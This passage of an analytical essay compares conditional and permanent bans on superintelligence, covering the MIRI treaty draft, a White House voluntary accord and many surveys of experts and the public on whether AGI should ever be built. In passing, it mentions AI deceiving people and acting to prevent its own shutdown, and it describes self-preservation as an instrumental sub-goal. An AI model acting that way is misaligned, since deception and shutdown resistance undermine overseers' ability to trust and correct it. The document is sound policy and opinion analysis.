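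Casar answered that AI too powerful to control must be banned, and Miotti had already written that slowing down would do "nothing" about the threat of extinction. Miotti's claim is too strong if safety research makes progress during the delay. The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. A conditional ban stops developers until someone shows that superintelligence is safe, whereas Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

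The White House chose a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" over a ban or a delay. Six technology executives, including Amodei and Elon Musk, signed it on September 29. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it sets no limit on what companies may build.

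### Where conditional and permanent bans differ

No legislature can bind its successors, so the Sanders and Casar ban would last only until Congress repealed it. A supposedly permanent law and a conditional one could therefore last equally long. But a ban with an expiry clause ends unless governments renew it, while a ban without one continues unless they agree to lift it.

The ban in the MIRI draft is meant to be conditional, but it has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that their methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists to use them. But changing the agreement would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the restrictions in place, and the other could escape them only by withdrawing. A country that withdrew would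 have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and would still risk air strikes if it then tried to build superintelligence.

An expiry clause would prevent one country from prolonging the ban, but the ban might then lapse during a quarrel before anyone had solved alignment. A ban with an expiry clause could still last a long time. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. People should prefer an expiry date to the veto only if they fear stagnation more than a reckless launch.

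The two kinds of ban also treat alignment research differently. A conditional ban has to permit it, including some work on capable models, or the ban's conditions can never be met. Supporters of a permanent ban could forbid all of it, which would leave fewer experiments to police. But if the ban failed, nobody would be prepared, so they have a reason to fund alignment research as insurance, even though it might tempt governments to lift the ban.

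MIRI's leaders and supporters of a permanent ban disagree more sharply about human enhancement. MIRI's leaders hope that cleverer people will solve alignment, and they list embryo editing as one way to produce such people. Countries would then have to abandon their ban on embryo editing, one of the prohibitions that seem to show a ban can last. Supporters of a permanent ban would see a generation of exceptional computer scientists as a danger, because some of them might discover how to train a superintelligence on a few chips. These supporters might have to restrict what enhanced people could study, or oppose enhancement itself.

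Governments could do most to make a permanent ban hard to reverse by targeting chip production. The MIRI draft leaves factories and existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. If governments dismantled both, a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to replace them, which would give others time to intervene. Supporters of a conditional ban have less reason to go that far, since they hope to use the chips eventually. Dismantling would also be expensive for people who have no interest in AI, because some of the same manufacturing processes are used to make the chips in their phones.

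## How many people hold each position

Few opinion polls can separate supporters of a permanent ban from supporters of a conditional one. Both groups think AI is developing too fast, and both would agree to a ban with no stated end. A handful of surveys have offered both "never" and some version of "not yet" as answers. The share choosing "never" ranges from 7% in a small survey of AI experts to 30% in a large poll of American adults.

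### Polls on two forums

In 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many longtermists write, posted a scale of 21 positions that ran from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Thirty-nine people marked where they stood:

- 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI.
- 26% wanted some form of pause now.
- 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold came first, such as a major disaster.
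- 31% wanted some other regulation.
- 5% were neutral.
- 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safety-minded American laboratory.

The 13% is five people. The voters chose to take part, so they weren't a random sample of the forum. Even if they had been, the true share could have been anywhere from about 6% to 27%. "Never" was also the most extreme option on the scale, so some people may have picked it just to register strong opposition.

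*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* offered the same positions to readers of LessWrong, but as separate comments to agree or disagree with. About 30 people voted. They most strongly favoured pausing now if the whole world did, and moderately favoured shutting AI down for decades. They strongly rejected the position that AGI should never be built. A pause by one country alone got almost no support. The organiser concluded that some critics are wrong to say that LessWrong's regulars want to accelerate AI in order to live forever, and that others are wrong to say they don't want AGI at all.

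Thirty volunteers are too few to establish either point, but letting people approve of several positions is a better way to find out what they think of "never". The LessWrong voters could do this and still rejected it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, 34 people preferred something else, but some of them might also have found a permanent ban acceptable.

A later poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what chance of "doom" would make it unacceptable to develop AGI. The median answer was 1%, from at most seven people. The organiser suggested that voters consider how likely a temporary pause was to become permanent and whether humanity would settle the universe without AGI, but didn't collect answers to either question. One participant would have accepted an 80% chance of doom, partly out of fear that a pause would last until falling birth rates caused an economic collapse that kept sentient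 beings from ever settling space. Most of that 80% was the chance of people peacefully losing control to AI, and that participant wanted a pause between AGI and superintelligence.

The organiser also asked people for the mildest outcome they would call doom. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count losing control to AI as doom, though many longtermists would call it an existential catastrophe. These voters may have agreed but used the word "doom" only for mass death.

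### AI researchers

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts when "we" should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part.

| Group | As fast as possible | Soon, but not as fast as possible | Eventually, but not soon | Never |
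|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| AI safety researchers | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Others | 29% | 29% | 43% | 0% |
| Everyone | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |

Not everyone finished the survey, and the percentages imply that about six people chose "never", five of them academics. Only about eight safety researchers answered, and most of those in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. None of them chose "never", even though they were the group most worried about catastrophe. "Eventually, but not soon" is only a rough match for a conditional ban, because someone can hope that AGI comes late without wanting governments to forbid it until then.

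Field also tested how well the experts knew the ideas behind AI safety, and found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The gap was larger on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought so, compared with 41% of the rest.

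Field suggests that some experts dismiss the risk because they haven't encountered the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Participants in his study read a short text, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence against his explanation, since a few pages may not be enough to change an expert's mind.

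His results, published in January 2025, are also getting old. In them, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but AGI may already exist if Brockman is right about Astra.

The scientific society AAAI (2025) included a survey in its report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people answered it. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a notable minority wanted to halt AGI research until someone works out how to fully control such systems, while most either opposed a halt or thought it unenforceable. Because the proposed halt was conditional, the minority could include people who wanted a permanent one. The majority could also include people who wanted a halt but thought nobody could enforce it.

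Researchers and the public differ more over conscious machines. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that could perceive and feel. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build it and 31% disagreed, compared with 17% and 59% of researchers. Fewer of the public, 31%, favoured an outright government ban. These answers don't apply to AGI in general, which might not feel anything. Most researchers thought AI could reach human-level performance at every task on the survey's list, including working as a judge or a therapist, without subjective experience.

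### The American public

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults along with its Statement on Superintelligence. The polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted the poll between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and asked about two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI would work autonomously and match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. "Superhuman" AI would be far better than the best people at virtually all of those tasks. The table combines results from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

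| How should developers proceed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the pollsters classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

About one American in six wanted a permanent ban on something like AGI, and three in ten wanted one on superintelligence. Those who answered "never" on superintelligence probably include both people who think, as Stop AI does, that nobody could ever confirm it is safe and people who would object even to a safe one. The pollsters didn't ask for a second choice, so nobody knows how many of the 34% who would wait for safety would prefer a rushed superintelligence to none.

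The Future of Life Institute has described the result in different ways. Its article on the poll says that 64% want superhuman AI either delayed until it is safe or never developed. Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says that 64% want to wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, which counts the 30% who said "never" as supporters of a conditional ban. The release also quotes Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, but the remaining 95% include about 11% who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes.

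Respondents rated possible benefits and risks before giving these answers. Two-thirds considered human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Fifty-eight percent considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, while 22% considered it a bad one, and 56% considered settling space a good reason. So the main hopes of transhumanists and longtermists appeal to most Americans, but more of them worry about extinction.

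Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored higher on a quiz about what AI can already do were more cautious. Of the highest scorers, 72% answered "never" or "not until safe" for superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so it partly measured awareness of the risks. By contrast, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the keenest on AI, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

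Many people also agreed with policies that conflict. When asked about one approach at a time, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until someone proves that advanced AI is safe. At least 37% must have supported both continuing development and pausing it. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation had the most support. Someone's agreement with one proposal is therefore weak evidence that they prefer it to the alternatives.

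### How the wording changes the result

Most polls measure opinion on the pace of AI and don't include "never build it" as an answer. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. People who think AGI should never be built would choose "too fast", but so would people who only want the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei proposes.

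In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share, 63%, saying "too quickly". But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while 19% thought the pace was right and 2% thought it too slow. The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost none of its respondents could have been counted as unsure. If the two polls are comparable, people without a firm opinion mostly say the pace is fine when they have to choose. Support for speeding up also depends on how detailed the question is. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. With a more detailed question, support for speeding up rose to 15%, while support for slowing down stayed at 72%.

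In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 1,001 registered voters chose between careful AI development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. A ban was not an option, so most of its supporters presumably chose careful development.

Questions about bans can be just as hard to interpret. In another AI Policy Institute poll from 2023, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence and 16% disagreed. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes the question as about "delaying" superintelligence, but its headline describes Americans as wanting to stop anyone from "ever" achieving it. The people who agreed could have meant either. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes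 a similar question about how strongly people support banning AGI that is smarter than humans. The question doesn't specify how long the ban would last, so a supporter of MIRI's treaty and a supporter of Stop AI could both choose the highest level of support.

The poll with the most extreme result also has the least reliable sample. In September 2025, Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reported that 46% of 1,787 readers wanted to stop AI development now because the risks were too great, and another 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards existed. The sample was nearly as large as the Future of Life Institute's, but it consisted of readers of a science website who chose to vote, and adding more such readers would not make it representative.

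Representative polls that ask about AI in general find much less support for stopping. In September 2026, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that "very few" thought AI should stop completely. Most wanted it to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely over a ban or no rules.

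These findings are compatible with the finding that 30% want nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, because stopping AI completely would also end its use in medical research. Many people in the CBS survey hoped that this use would lead to breakthroughs.
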